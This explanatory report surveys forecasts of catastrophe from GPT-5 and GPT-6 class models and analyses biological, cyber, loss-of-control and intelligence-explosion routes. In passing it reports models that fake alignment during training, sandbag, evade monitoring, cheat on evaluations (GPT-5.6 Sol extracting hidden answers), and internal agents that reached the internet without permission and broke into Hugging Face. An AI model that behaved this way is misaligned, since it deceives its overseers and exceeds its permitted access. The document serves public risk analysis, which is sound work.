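# Could a GPT-5 or GPT-6 class model pose an unacceptable risk of catastrophe? The estimates and why they differ

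## What the question asks and the terms it depends on

GPT-5 and GPT-6 are two generations of large language model from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Further training turns it into an assistant that can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Starting in 2023, before either model existed, people who feared advanced AI argued about how likely the next OpenAI models were to cause a disaster, possibly one that nobody would survive. Some thought the next model would almost certainly be fine, while others thought the chance of disaster could be as high as one in two. OpenAI has since released both models, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

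Whether such a model poses an unacceptable risk depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how high a probability is acceptable. Two people who agree that the chance is one in 1,000 can still disagree about whether to accept it, because one of them thinks faster cures for disease are worth that risk. A person's or official body's *acceptable-risk level* is the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still let a model go ahead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term *Faust parameter* for a similar threshold, the highest probability of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, that a person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

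### The pause letter and the people who worry

The best-known early call to pause before GPT-5 is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories could not quickly agree on one. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check them. Other work on AI could continue. The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak.

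The signatories gave no probability. They listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control over civilisation, and they put the burden of proof on developers, who were to make sure that their systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Someone who expected GPT-5 to be harmless could therefore have signed because nobody could yet prove it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe and the public supports it. The 2025 statement applies to AI at a particular level of ability, whereas the 2023 letter applied to whatever came after GPT-4.

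PauseAI is a campaign group of volunteers and local chapters under a non-profit organisation. It announced its first protest, outside OpenAI, in May 2023. According to its *FAQ*, the group wants governments to sign a treaty halting development of more powerful general-purpose AI until developers can prove it safe and it is under democratic control. Almost all existing AI would stay legal.

The advocates whose judgements are at issue include campaigners as well as safety researchers inside and outside the AI companies. Other people share the fear but oppose a pause, or oppose one now. Some of them would stop development only when tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Others think large companies, which governments can at least watch, are less dangerous than independent researchers, whom nobody watches.

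The groups overlap. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, took part in the 2023 letter and is also an investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies whose work the letter would have stopped. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from a month after GPT-4 came out, Tallinn said he invested to have some influence inside the companies.

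### What "GPT-5" and "GPT-6" meant before they existed

People on all sides of this argument use the term *frontier models*, which PauseAI describes as the largest general-purpose AI systems. The term is relative, because a model is at the frontier only until better ones overtake it. GPT-4o was one of the leading models of 2024, and OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

In 2023 and 2024, "GPT-5" and "GPT-6" referred to unreleased frontier models. The names implied a level of *training compute*, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number version, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A GPT-5 on that trend would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Three increases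 of that size would have made GPT-5's training compute about a million times GPT-2's, and a fourth would have brought GPT-6 to about 10^29 operations.

Steps of this size worried people partly because nobody could tell in advance which abilities would come with them. A model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows, but individual abilities can improve suddenly, and a harmful one could do the same. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, gave Tallinn an example from a test of hindsight bias. The questions describe someone who took a good bet and lost, and ask whether taking it was the right decision. Larger models had been getting worse at this, and GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-3, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

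Forecasters did not all estimate risk over the same interval. Tallinn put the risk at 1 to 50% per generation, where a generation means a tenfold increase in compute. On the old scale, a whole GPT number is two such generations, or a hundredfold increase. For small risks, the risk per GPT number is therefore about twice Tallinn's risk per generation.

### What OpenAI released under those names

Many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Unlike earlier GPT generations, the model that OpenAI eventually sold as GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was an attempt at "GPT-5".

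The explanation lies in how developers divide training compute. Until 2024 they typically used about 100 times as much on pre-training, in which a model learns from raw text, as on post-training, which shapes it for use. Around September 2024 researchers found much better post-training methods, which produced the "reasoning" models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. OpenAI was short of time and facing strong competitors, so it applied the new methods to a smaller model.

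Old forecasts about "GPT-5" are hard to check against events because the name probably meant something different when they were made. A person who gave odds in early 2024 probably had in mind a model with a hundred times the compute of GPT-4. The GPT-5 released in August 2025 was more capable than GPT-4, but not because of a hundredfold increase in compute. GPT-6 is closer to what that forecaster expected. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came out of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The number of chips isn't enough to work out whether compute increased a hundredfold.

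Several other releases came between GPT-5 and GPT-6. The dates below are from OpenAI's *GPT-5 and the new era of work* (2025), *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) and *Model Release Notes*, except for Astra, where the source is Axios.

| Model | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | New default model in ChatGPT |
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | Variant for programming |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | Programming model for long projects |
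| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Programming agent that users can steer while it works |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | Model for professional work across many software tools |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 (preview), 9 July 2026 (ChatGPT) | Flagship of the GPT-5.6 series |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Released to selected organisations first, then to paying users |

Models in the GPT-5 series differ a great deal. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests new models, estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, up from its earlier estimate of about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5. The fivefold difference is only a rough guide because METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated often,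 for instance by extracting hidden answers. The 11.3-hour estimate counts those attempts as failures. Counting them as successes raises it above 270 hours, and METR considers none of its figures for the model robust. Even so, a finding in August 2025 that GPT-5 was safe would not show that GPT-5.6 is safe.

A version number no longer identifies a single level of capability. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has used the number for a generation and separate names for tiers of capability within it. Sol is the strongest tier, while the cheaper Terra performs about as well as the older GPT-5.5. Other companies' models can also match OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models across many tests, gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points in September 2026, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and six points above GPT-5.6 Sol. This report therefore uses *model class* to mean a group of models with roughly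 the same capability, whichever company made them. By the Artificial Analysis score, Claude Fable 5.1 is a GPT-6 class model.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or worse. An *existential catastrophe* is the much narrower case of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Estimates of the two do not belong in one ranking. Tallinn's estimate of 1 to 50% was for a "life-ending disaster", so his estimate for a disaster that kills at least thousands would have to be at least as high.

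The harm can come from *misuse*, when people use a model to make a biological weapon or attack computer systems, for example, or from *loss of control*, when a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Companies try to prevent both with *safeguards*: training models to refuse some requests, limiting who has access, monitoring use and protecting the model from theft. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a company's own rules require particular safeguards. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical, and Astra is the first model it has rated Critical for cybersecurity.

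The answer also depends heavily on *monitorability*, or how well people or other software can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning and actions. If a model is hard to monitor, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### Three probabilities that people confuse

*Per-model risk* is the probability that building and releasing one particular model leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. If an attacker could do the same damage with either of two rival models, withdrawing one would prevent little, so the per-model risk of each would be low even if the class as a whole were dangerous. A company deciding on a single release may care most about per-model risk. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted every laboratory to stop at once, so the risk from the whole class is a better measure of what they hoped to prevent.

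*P(doom)* is a person's overall probability that AI, over some long period, causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. It covers every model built in that period, as well as slow developments that no single model causes, such as people handing decisions to AI one after another until they no longer control anything important. People use the term loosely. PauseAI defines it as the "probability of bad outcomes" and reports estimates from AI safety researchers ranging from 2% to 97%.

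The group also cites an average of about 14% among AI researchers in general, and asks whether anyone would board a new aeroplane if its engineers gave it that chance of crashing. The comparison is fair enough for the whole development of superintelligence, but applying the 14% to GPT-5 alone would confuse p(doom) with per-model risk.

The gap between the two can be very wide. Take someone whose p(doom) is 50% and who puts the per-model risk of the next model at one in 10,000. If every later model were equally safe, it would take about 6,900 of them to bring the total to 50%, so this person must expect the risk to climb. Say they foresee five large steps in capability, with chances of existential catastrophe of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 44%, each on the assumption that the world has survived the earlier steps. The chance of surviving all five is

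0.9999 × 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.498

and p(doom) comes out at about 50%. The numbers are invented, but PauseAI's stated view has the same shape. Asked whether GPT-4 will kill everyone, the group answers no, and adds that most of the next models probably won't be an existential threat either, but that one eventually will be if companies keep building more powerful ones. People who think this way can march against a model they believe to be nearly harmless, because they want the means of stopping in place before a dangerous one arrives.

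A *point of no return* is the moment after which nobody can prevent a catastrophe, even if the harm comes later. For example, a model might copy itself to computers its developer cannot find, or help train its successor and plant a flaw that people discover years later. For Tallinn, the most obvious candidate was the moment when AI systems become better than any human researcher at developing AI, since even more capable systems could then appear without human help and perhaps without anyone's consent.

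The chance that one model carries the world past a point of no return is part of that model's per-model risk. But per-model risk also includes harm the world can recover from, such as a cyberattack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world could also pass a point of no return through the combined effect of many models, none of which made the difference alone. The timing differs too. If someone said in 2024 that GPT-5 might carry the world past a point of no return, a year without a catastrophe after its release would not prove them wrong.

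## What people estimated for GPT-5 and GPT-6 before they were built

When people first gave odds for GPT-5, OpenAI was not yet training it. An early version of the 2023 pause letter stated that training had begun. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, corrected this while speaking by video to an MIT event and said the company would not start "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. In May 2023 he told a Senate hearing under oath that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, and in November he confirmed that the company was working on it. The forecasters of 2023 therefore had to base their estimates on GPT-4, its predecessors and the trend across those models.

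Few people wrote down a number. Their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 50%, partly because they had different outcomes in mind.

### Jaan Tallinn: 1 to 50% for each tenfold increase in compute

Tallinn gave the highest estimate, in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, which Labenz recorded four weeks and a day after GPT-4's release, or about 12 April 2023. Labenz had asked for the odds of a serious catastrophe within two, five or ten years. Tallinn answered by the step instead of by the year, giving his 1 to 50% for each tenfold increase in compute. Such increases were then coming every 6 to 18 months. For a single figure he took the geometric mean of the two ends:

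√(1% × 50%) ≈ 7%

A geometric mean is a natural choice when the ends of a range are so far apart, because 7% is about seven times 1% and 50% is about seven times 7%. But it is lower than the probability the range implies. Suppose Tallinn thought the true risk was equally likely to fall anywhere between 1% and 50% on a scale of multiples. His overall chance of disaster at the next step would then be the average across all those possibilities, and the high ones pull it up:

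(50% − 1%) / ln 50 ≈ 12.5%

The choice of average nearly doubles the estimate. Tallinn was answering off the cuff and probably didn't intend that much precision, which is a reason to give the range more weight than the 7%.

Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes two of these steps. At 7% a step, the risk for GPT-5 is 1 − 0.93², or about 13.5%, and the range becomes 2% to 75%. These figures apply to the GPT-5 that people expected in 2023. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so by Tallinn's rule GPT-4.5 was the riskier experiment.

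His reasons had to do with how companies make these models, a method he called "summon and tame". A company spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a system on raw data, without knowing what abilities will emerge, and then tries to make it behave. Taming selects for good behaviour, but many different motives can produce the same behaviour. Tallinn was most scared of a model realising that it is in training and acting out the goal its developers want, so that they keep it and eventually let it out. He thought that taming worked on systems that weren't very powerful and might not work for much longer.

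This argument is a reason not to rule out disaster, but it doesn't imply any particular probability. Someone could accept all of it and still put the risk from the next system at one in 1,000, because they think that system would also be too weak to do much harm. Tallinn's wide range fairly reflects how little he thought anyone knew.

He applied the same range to every company. In his experience, Anthropic had much more of a safety culture than its rivals, but he considered that a second-order effect compared with the risk of the experiment itself. He thought better methods could reduce the risk. Labenz described starting with a small model and enlarging it during training, which might let researchers understand the small version first. Tallinn replied that this would not guarantee safety in the long run but might make the next generation safe enough to take one more step. He was also interested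 in replacing what he called blind training runs with runs that developers would test at every stage.

After Tallinn gave the 7% figure, Labenz asked whether the world had just survived a risk of that size with GPT-4. Tallinn said he wanted to answer no, but that he was anchored by knowing how it had turned out. Given what he knew after GPT-3, and without a close look at how OpenAI trained GPT-4, he thought it would have been unreasonable to put the risk below 1%. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also did not rule out one part of that risk. It concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that further research was needed.

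Labenz said he couldn't really argue with Tallinn's 1%. He had tried an early version of GPT-4 six months before, and the size of the improvement had affected him strongly. Yet earlier in the same conversation he had said it was pretty safe to say that a system as powerful as GPT-4 would not get out of control. The two statements are compatible only if one separates what people could have known before training from what they could see afterwards. Tallinn's 1 to 50% is a pre-training estimate, made before anyone has tested the model.

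Tallinn mentioned GPT-6 once, without giving a number. Programmers had begun running GPT-4 in a loop that let it set itself tasks and use software tools. One such project, BabyAGI, began as about 105 lines of code, according to Labenz. Another, ChaosGPT, had deliberately destructive goals. Tallinn saw some good in these experiments, because people could learn how things might go wrong while the models were still incompetent. But with GPT-6 inside ChaosGPT, he said, "you might not be safe at all anymore". The danger there is that someone with a death wish misuses a released model, whereas most of his argument for the 1 to 50% concerned what training might produce.

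### Warnings about GPT-5 that came without a number

Tallinn had become worried about AI in 2009 after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. In March 2023, Yudkowsky discussed GPT-5 by name in a passage about self-awareness in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He agreed that existing AI systems were probably only imitating talk of self-awareness from their training data, but said nobody actually knew, because people understood so little about what went on inside them. He argued that if GPT-5 was as big a step from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-3, people could no longer justifiably say it was "probably not" self-aware.

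Yudkowsky concluded that developers who can't tell whether they are creating a self-aware being have no idea what they are doing, and that this is dangerous enough that they should stop. His argument rests on ignorance about GPT-5, gives no probability of catastrophe, and depends on the step to GPT-5 being as large as he supposed. He and his co-author Nate Soares place the extinction threat in later systems far more capable than ChatGPT, so his very high p(doom) is not a forecast for GPT-5.

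Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt, came closer to naming the GPT-5 and GPT-6 years as dangerous. In *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, Colbourn (2023) wrote in October that the amounts of compute expected between 2025 and 2028 meant "probably AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. In May 2023, Colbourn had written that AGI was basically here and that the world might have only months to impose strict limits on compute and data if it wanted a strong chance of survival. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, both inside Colbourn's window. Colbourn thought AGI would probably arrive in that window and would probably be fatal, so must have seen a substantial risk in the models of those years, but did not estimate the risk from each one.

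### Joseph Miller: one in 10,000 for GPT-5

The lowest estimate came from Joseph Miller, a PauseAI protester. In *Why I'm doing PauseAI*, published in spring 2024, he wrote that GPT-5 was very unlikely to cause the end of the world. He also guessed that it was more likely to kill him than an asteroid, a supervolcano, a plane crash or a brain tumour.

In the discussion below the post, Miller put the chance of extinction from GPT-5 at about one in 10,000, which was also about the most risk he would accept from each new GPT. In the same comment, he listed the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, including one in 10,000 for supervolcanoes. By these estimates, releasing GPT-5 would carry about as much risk as a hundred years of supervolcanoes, which is low compared with other estimates in this debate but very high for a commercial product.

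The post lists several ways GPT-5 might surprise everyone. Since nobody could predict a new model's abilities, the gap between GPT-4 and superhuman ability might be small. GPT-5 might be extremely good at interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and use that skill to improve itself by changing its own *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. It might be devious enough to pass tests in which people see only its answers. Or it might already be too late by the time training finished.

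One reader found the idea of GPT-5 rewriting its weights odd and proposed a more ordinary scenario. Copies of GPT-5, running in parallel for millions of hours in total, would find a way to train equally powerful models for a hundredth of the cost, and the method would become public. Many more institutions could then build such models, making a voluntary agreement among all of them impossible. This would take the world past a point of no return without GPT-5 attacking anyone. Miller replied that he had been imagining OpenAI deliberately giving the model access to its weights to see what would happen, and he agreed that GPT-5 was more likely to speed up research in general.

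Another reader thought Miller's paragraph of possibilities was too weak for how much his argument relied on it. This reader doubted that the gap between GPT-4 and superhuman ability was small or that GPT-5 would be extremely good at interpretability, and expected it to take several years for either to become a serious possibility. This expected delay was an important reason the reader didn't yet support a pause. Miller answered that he was doubtful too, "but I am not 1 in 10,000 confident".

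Miller's answer points to something that people easily miss when they call a scenario unlikely. Someone who is 99% sure that GPT-5 won't come close to superhuman ability has left a 1% chance that it will, and 1% is a hundred times Miller's figure. But a surprisingly capable GPT-5 would not automatically kill everyone. If there is a 1% chance of the surprise, and a 1% chance that extinction follows from it, the risk is

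0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. These inputs are invented, and nobody in the discussion offered their own. With a 10% chance at each stage the answer would be 1%, and with 0.1% at each it would be one in a million. Miller's number is a reasonable guess, but the argument in the post could support others a long way from it in either direction.

Miller told the same reader that what mattered was whether GPT-6 would pose an unacceptable risk, but he gave no probability that it would. In the post he wrote that few people were working directly on how to stop anyone from building GPT-6, and that he found it hard to imagine governments preventing Microsoft from building a $100 billion AI data centre by 2028. Few researchers expected robust technical solutions to be ready when GPT-6's training began.

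Miller thought protest, the backup plan, had to start early because people react too late to exponential growth. Miller expected AI to become a major public issue only when it threatened people's jobs, and an existing small movement could then grow quickly.

To show that OpenAI was careless, Miller wrote that it had refused to give the British government access to GPT-5 for testing before release. On 17 May he added a note that this was probably false. He also wrote that OpenAI was rapidly losing safety researchers. When a reader objected that his links showed only two departures, Miller said he knew of five in under six months. Jan Leike then left, and OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which had worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. One participant afterwards more than halved their estimate of how much core safety work the company was doing.

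Late in the discussion, someone raised a problem for any forecast tied to the size of training runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said in a late 2024 talk that gains from larger training runs were slowing. Progress was increasingly coming from letting models compute for longer when they answer, so a campaign to stop bigger training runs might miss the source of the next improvement. Miller called this a great point but did not think it changed much for PauseAI. It matters more for Tallinn's estimate, which counts tenfold increases in training compute, because letting models compute for longer can make them more dangerous without such an increase.

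### One per cent, and PauseAI's own answer

The reader who doubted Miller's scenarios had also asked whether PauseAI was clear that GPT-5 would almost certainly be fine. Miller replied that the post was only his own view and that the group did not require its members to share a view. He expected the main organisers to agree that GPT-5 was very unlikely to end the world, but he wasn't sure whether they thought the risk was acceptable.

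Another commenter then estimated about a 1% chance that GPT-5 would lead to an existential catastrophe or to a point of no return, and called that unacceptably high. The commenter gave no reasons and began with "Idk", so the figure was more a rough feeling than a calculation. It is a hundred times Miller's estimate, perhaps partly because it covers a broader outcome, though Miller had also listed the possibility that it would be too late once the model was trained.

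"Very unlikely" can fairly describe both 1% and 0.01%, so two protesters in May 2024 could have agreed that GPT-5 was very unlikely to kill them even though their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred.

PauseAI as an organisation gave no number. An undated answer in its FAQ says that current models, and probably most of the next ones, are not an existential threat. The FAQ mentions events of 2023 as recent, but the same text was still online in April 2026, when the current models included GPT-5.4. As a forecast from 2023, the answer allows a small possibility that GPT-5 would be an exception. Someone reading it in 2026 would take it to mean that the early GPT-5 models are not an existential threat, and that the same small possibility applies to GPT-6.

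PauseAI says that superintelligence could take months or decades, that people often grossly underestimate the pace of progress, and that everyone should act as though very little time remains. This policy doesn't depend on knowing which model will be dangerous. It would be reasonable at a wide range of probabilities for GPT-5, so we can't infer from it which probability the group believed.

### People who expected GPT-5 to be safe

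Opponents of an early pause seldom gave a figure for GPT-5 either, so their low estimates mostly have to be inferred from what they said about timing. *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a short post, argued that a pause can make sense even if the baseline risk of ruin from AI is "only" 5%. One opponent replied that 5% was far too high and that they would wait to call for a pause until there was "a significant chance of imminent danger". They thought GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 might all come out without anything very bad happening, which would discredit people who had demanded a pause before then. Someone who puts the total existential risk from AI well under 5% must put the risk from GPT-5 at least that low, because the total includes it.

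Others had a more specific reason to be relaxed. Tallinn's most obvious point of no return, AI that develops better AI without human help, requires a system that can replace a human researcher. One writer on AI risk said before GPT-5's release, "I just don't think GPT-5 will be that good". This prediction about ability is easier to check than a probability of extinction, but it doesn't cover misuse. A model that is useless as an independent researcher could still help somebody attack a power grid.

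Some people with serious long-term fears thought the world had a limited willingness to pause and should save it for later. In their view, a voluntary pause in 2023 might use up the chance to pause when models were far more dangerous. Their position assumes that GPT-5 would be much safer than its successors, though not necessarily risk-free.

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson was puzzled that some people had signed the 2023 letter while playing down what GPT models could do. He wrote that if their reason was ordinary social harm, they should openly say that the world should also have paused the printing press to avert Europe's religious wars, or radio to prevent the rise of Hitler. Otherwise, the case for a pause depended on whether generative AI posed an unprecedented near-term risk. His challenge applies to signatories who worried about propaganda and lost jobs, but less to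 Tallinn, who thought the models were powerful and said what he feared from them.

*Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, whose title mirrors Miller's, argues that continued progress is the sensible default because AI is already improving people's lives. It accepts that people could use AI for evil, and adds that this is true of every technology in history. The writer, closer to an ordinary enthusiast, has a PhD, uses ChatGPT daily and had tried to turn language models into agents, which "doesn't really work". Those failures were decent evidence about the models of the time but weaker evidence about GPT-5, because the dispute was over what a new generation would be able to do.

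### An estimate for GPT-6 after GPT-5 had come out

By late 2025, GPT-5 was on sale and GPT-6 was the next concern. One forum writer was pretty sure that the next generation, meaning GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude 5, would be safe, but did not think anyone could put the risk below 0.4%. The risk was that a model would make it inevitable that everyone dies, even if the deaths come later.

The writer reached 0.4% by adding up four possible mistakes, and thought that nobody could be more than 99.9% sure of avoiding any one of them:

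- Capability might jump between GPT-5 and GPT-6 in a way that past trends didn't predict.
- Existing models might be *sandbagging*, or deliberately hiding how capable they are.
- Taking over the world, or improving itself too fast for anyone to respond, might require less ability than people assume.
- There might be some other mistake that the writer hadn't thought of.

Four chances of 0.1% do add up to about 0.4%, but that is the chance of a mistake, which might not lead to catastrophe. After an unexpected jump in capability, for example, GPT-6 might still be too weak to take over, or have no tendency to try. If one such mistake in ten ended in disaster, the same reasoning would give 0.04%. The 0.4% is therefore better read as a rough guess than as the minimum the writer presented it as.

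The writer was asked whether the same post could have appeared a year earlier and said yes, though the risk had since gone up a bit, mainly because AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Each new model had also lowered the risk slightly by adding a point to the trend and making it a little more reliable, but the writer thought that being closer to AGI outweighed this.

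One participant gave a reason to single out the 2026 models. Most AI companies were still running their models on servers with 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, which limited how large a model they could afford to offer. Newer Nvidia systems had 14 to 20 terabytes, and a coming Google system would have 49, so much larger models would become practical in 2026. At the same time, researchers were concentrating on *continual learning*, a model's ability to keep learning from its work after training. If a company could automate that process, it could direct the model to learn whatever it was bad at. Another participant agreed that continual learning might be the missing piece, but thought the world was probably all right for "another generation or so".

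The table puts these views side by side, including several that came without a number.

| Person or group | Date | Model | Estimate | Outcome meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | March 2023 | GPT-5, if as large a step as GPT-4 | None | Developers unable to tell whether the model is self-aware |
| Tallinn | April 2023 | Each tenfold increase in compute | 1 to 50%, single figure 7% | Life-ending disaster |
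| Tallinn | April 2023 | GPT-4, judged by what he knew before its release | At least 1% | Life-ending disaster |
| Tallinn | April 2023 | GPT-6 in an agent with destructive goals | None; "might not be safe at all" | Not specified |
| Colbourn | October 2023 | Systems trained with 2025 to 2028 levels of compute | "Probably AGI"; no figure per model | Arrival of AGI, which he expected to be fatal by default |
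| Miller | Spring 2024 | GPT-5 | About 0.01% | Human extinction |
| Commenter on Miller's post | 2024 | GPT-5 | About 1% | Existential catastrophe or a point of no return |
| PauseAI | Undated, online in April 2026 | Current models and most of the next ones | None; probably no threat | Existential threat |
| Sceptic of an early pause | Undated | GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 | None; well under 5% for AI as a whole | Overall doom |
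| Forum writer | Late 2025 | GPT-6 or Claude 5 | At least 0.4% | A path that inevitably ends in everyone dying |

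## How one model could lead to a catastrophe, and how the probability is built up

Miller's one in 10,000 and the commenter's 1% were guesses at the probability of a whole sequence of events, from OpenAI finishing GPT-5 to the end of the world. Splitting that sequence into steps makes it easier to see where people making such guesses disagree. The model must be able to do something dangerous, and a person or the model itself must try to do it. The safeguards must then fail, and the damage must be more than anyone can contain or repair.

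Four routes to catastrophe get most of the attention: biological misuse, cyberattack, loss of control, and accelerating AI research that produces a more dangerous model before anyone is ready. The last two can begin with a model its developer never releases.

### Biological misuse

On this route, a person uses a model to help make and release a pathogen. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI studied one version, in which an individual or a group of up to five people starts an epidemic. A model could help them identify a suitable virus, learn the laboratory skills needed to make it, or plan the operation so that nobody notices.

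The experts Righetti interviewed didn't think any single obstacle blocks every attempt, or that removing it would make every attempt succeed. Many compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes, so an attack gets through only where the holes line up. Removing one defence raises the risk somewhat, while removing several can multiply it.

Somebody must also want to kill a great many people, and few do. That person then has to get past the developer's safeguards. Defences outside AI companies might also stop them. Many suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, for example, and the police may find the laboratory.

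Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Still, humanity has recovered from every epidemic so far. This route is much more likely to kill thousands or millions of people than to cause extinction.

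### Cyberattack

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, divides a typical cyberattack into several stages. The attackers choose targets and look for weaknesses, develop a way to exploit them, and keep their access long enough to steal or destroy what they came for. Human hackers already do this, so a model adds danger mainly if it makes attacks more skilled or more numerous. A model that could carry out every stage without help would allow attacks on a far larger scale, because attackers would no longer need a skilled person for each one.

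Plenty of criminals and governments already want to break into computers. For a capable model that they can get hold of, an attempt is close to certain, and there will be many. Even a small chance of success per attempt then adds up. If 1,000 independent attacks each had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI allow for this by estimating the number of attackers and how many attempts each makes in a year. They also estimate the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.

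Developers can block requests for malicious software and ban the accounts that make them. Neither measure works against an attacker who runs an *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download) on a private computer. The remaining defence is to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and defenders can also use AI to do this. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other here because both are largely digital.

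Much of the damage is reversible. Operators can restore data from backups and fix the flaw, but they cannot undo a patient's death caused by a hospital losing power. Theft is harder to reverse than data loss, especially theft of a powerful model's weights, which the thief can copy and pass on. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, goes further, stating in one passage that containing dangerous capabilities is no longer feasible once they have spread.

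### Loss of control

Here the attempt comes from the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions: the model has the necessary abilities, it has a tendency to use them harmfully, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The abilities include carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising a test, avoiding monitoring and copying itself to other computers.

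Someone might cause the harmful tendency by telling a model to escape human control, but people more often worry that training will produce it by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. That did no harm in a game, but a very capable system with the same fault might resist people who tried to correct it.

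Opportunity depends on what the model can reach and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot can reach very little, but a model that writes software inside an AI company may have a lot of computing power and a way to reach its own weights. Keeping a model internal therefore doesn't remove this risk. Chan and colleagues describe how agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet without permission and broke into another company, Hugging Face.

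The barriers are testing before use, limits on access, monitoring, and people who can switch the model off. The mathematician Olle Häggström has little faith in testing. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he argues that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. He adds that the results mean little if the model is able and inclined to deceive its testers, and that testers can't assume it isn't. This is a good argument against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but tests still have some value for someone estimating a probability, unless that person already thinks deception is likely. Häggström also doubts that a model needs a robot body to be dangerous, because it could persuade people to act for it.

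The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so irreversibility is largely part of the definition. If a model's operators catch the problem within an hour, it is an incident they can learn from. Some experts consider loss of control implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities, others because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Evidence of a much more capable model should worry the first group more than the second.

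### AI research that runs ahead of its overseers

A model good enough to do AI research could contribute to a catastrophe while doing exactly what its developer wants. The developer could use it to build a better model, which would do the next round of research faster, and so on. Chan and colleagues call the extreme case an *intelligence explosion*, in which advances that would have taken years take months or less. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so some people inside the AI companies share this worry.

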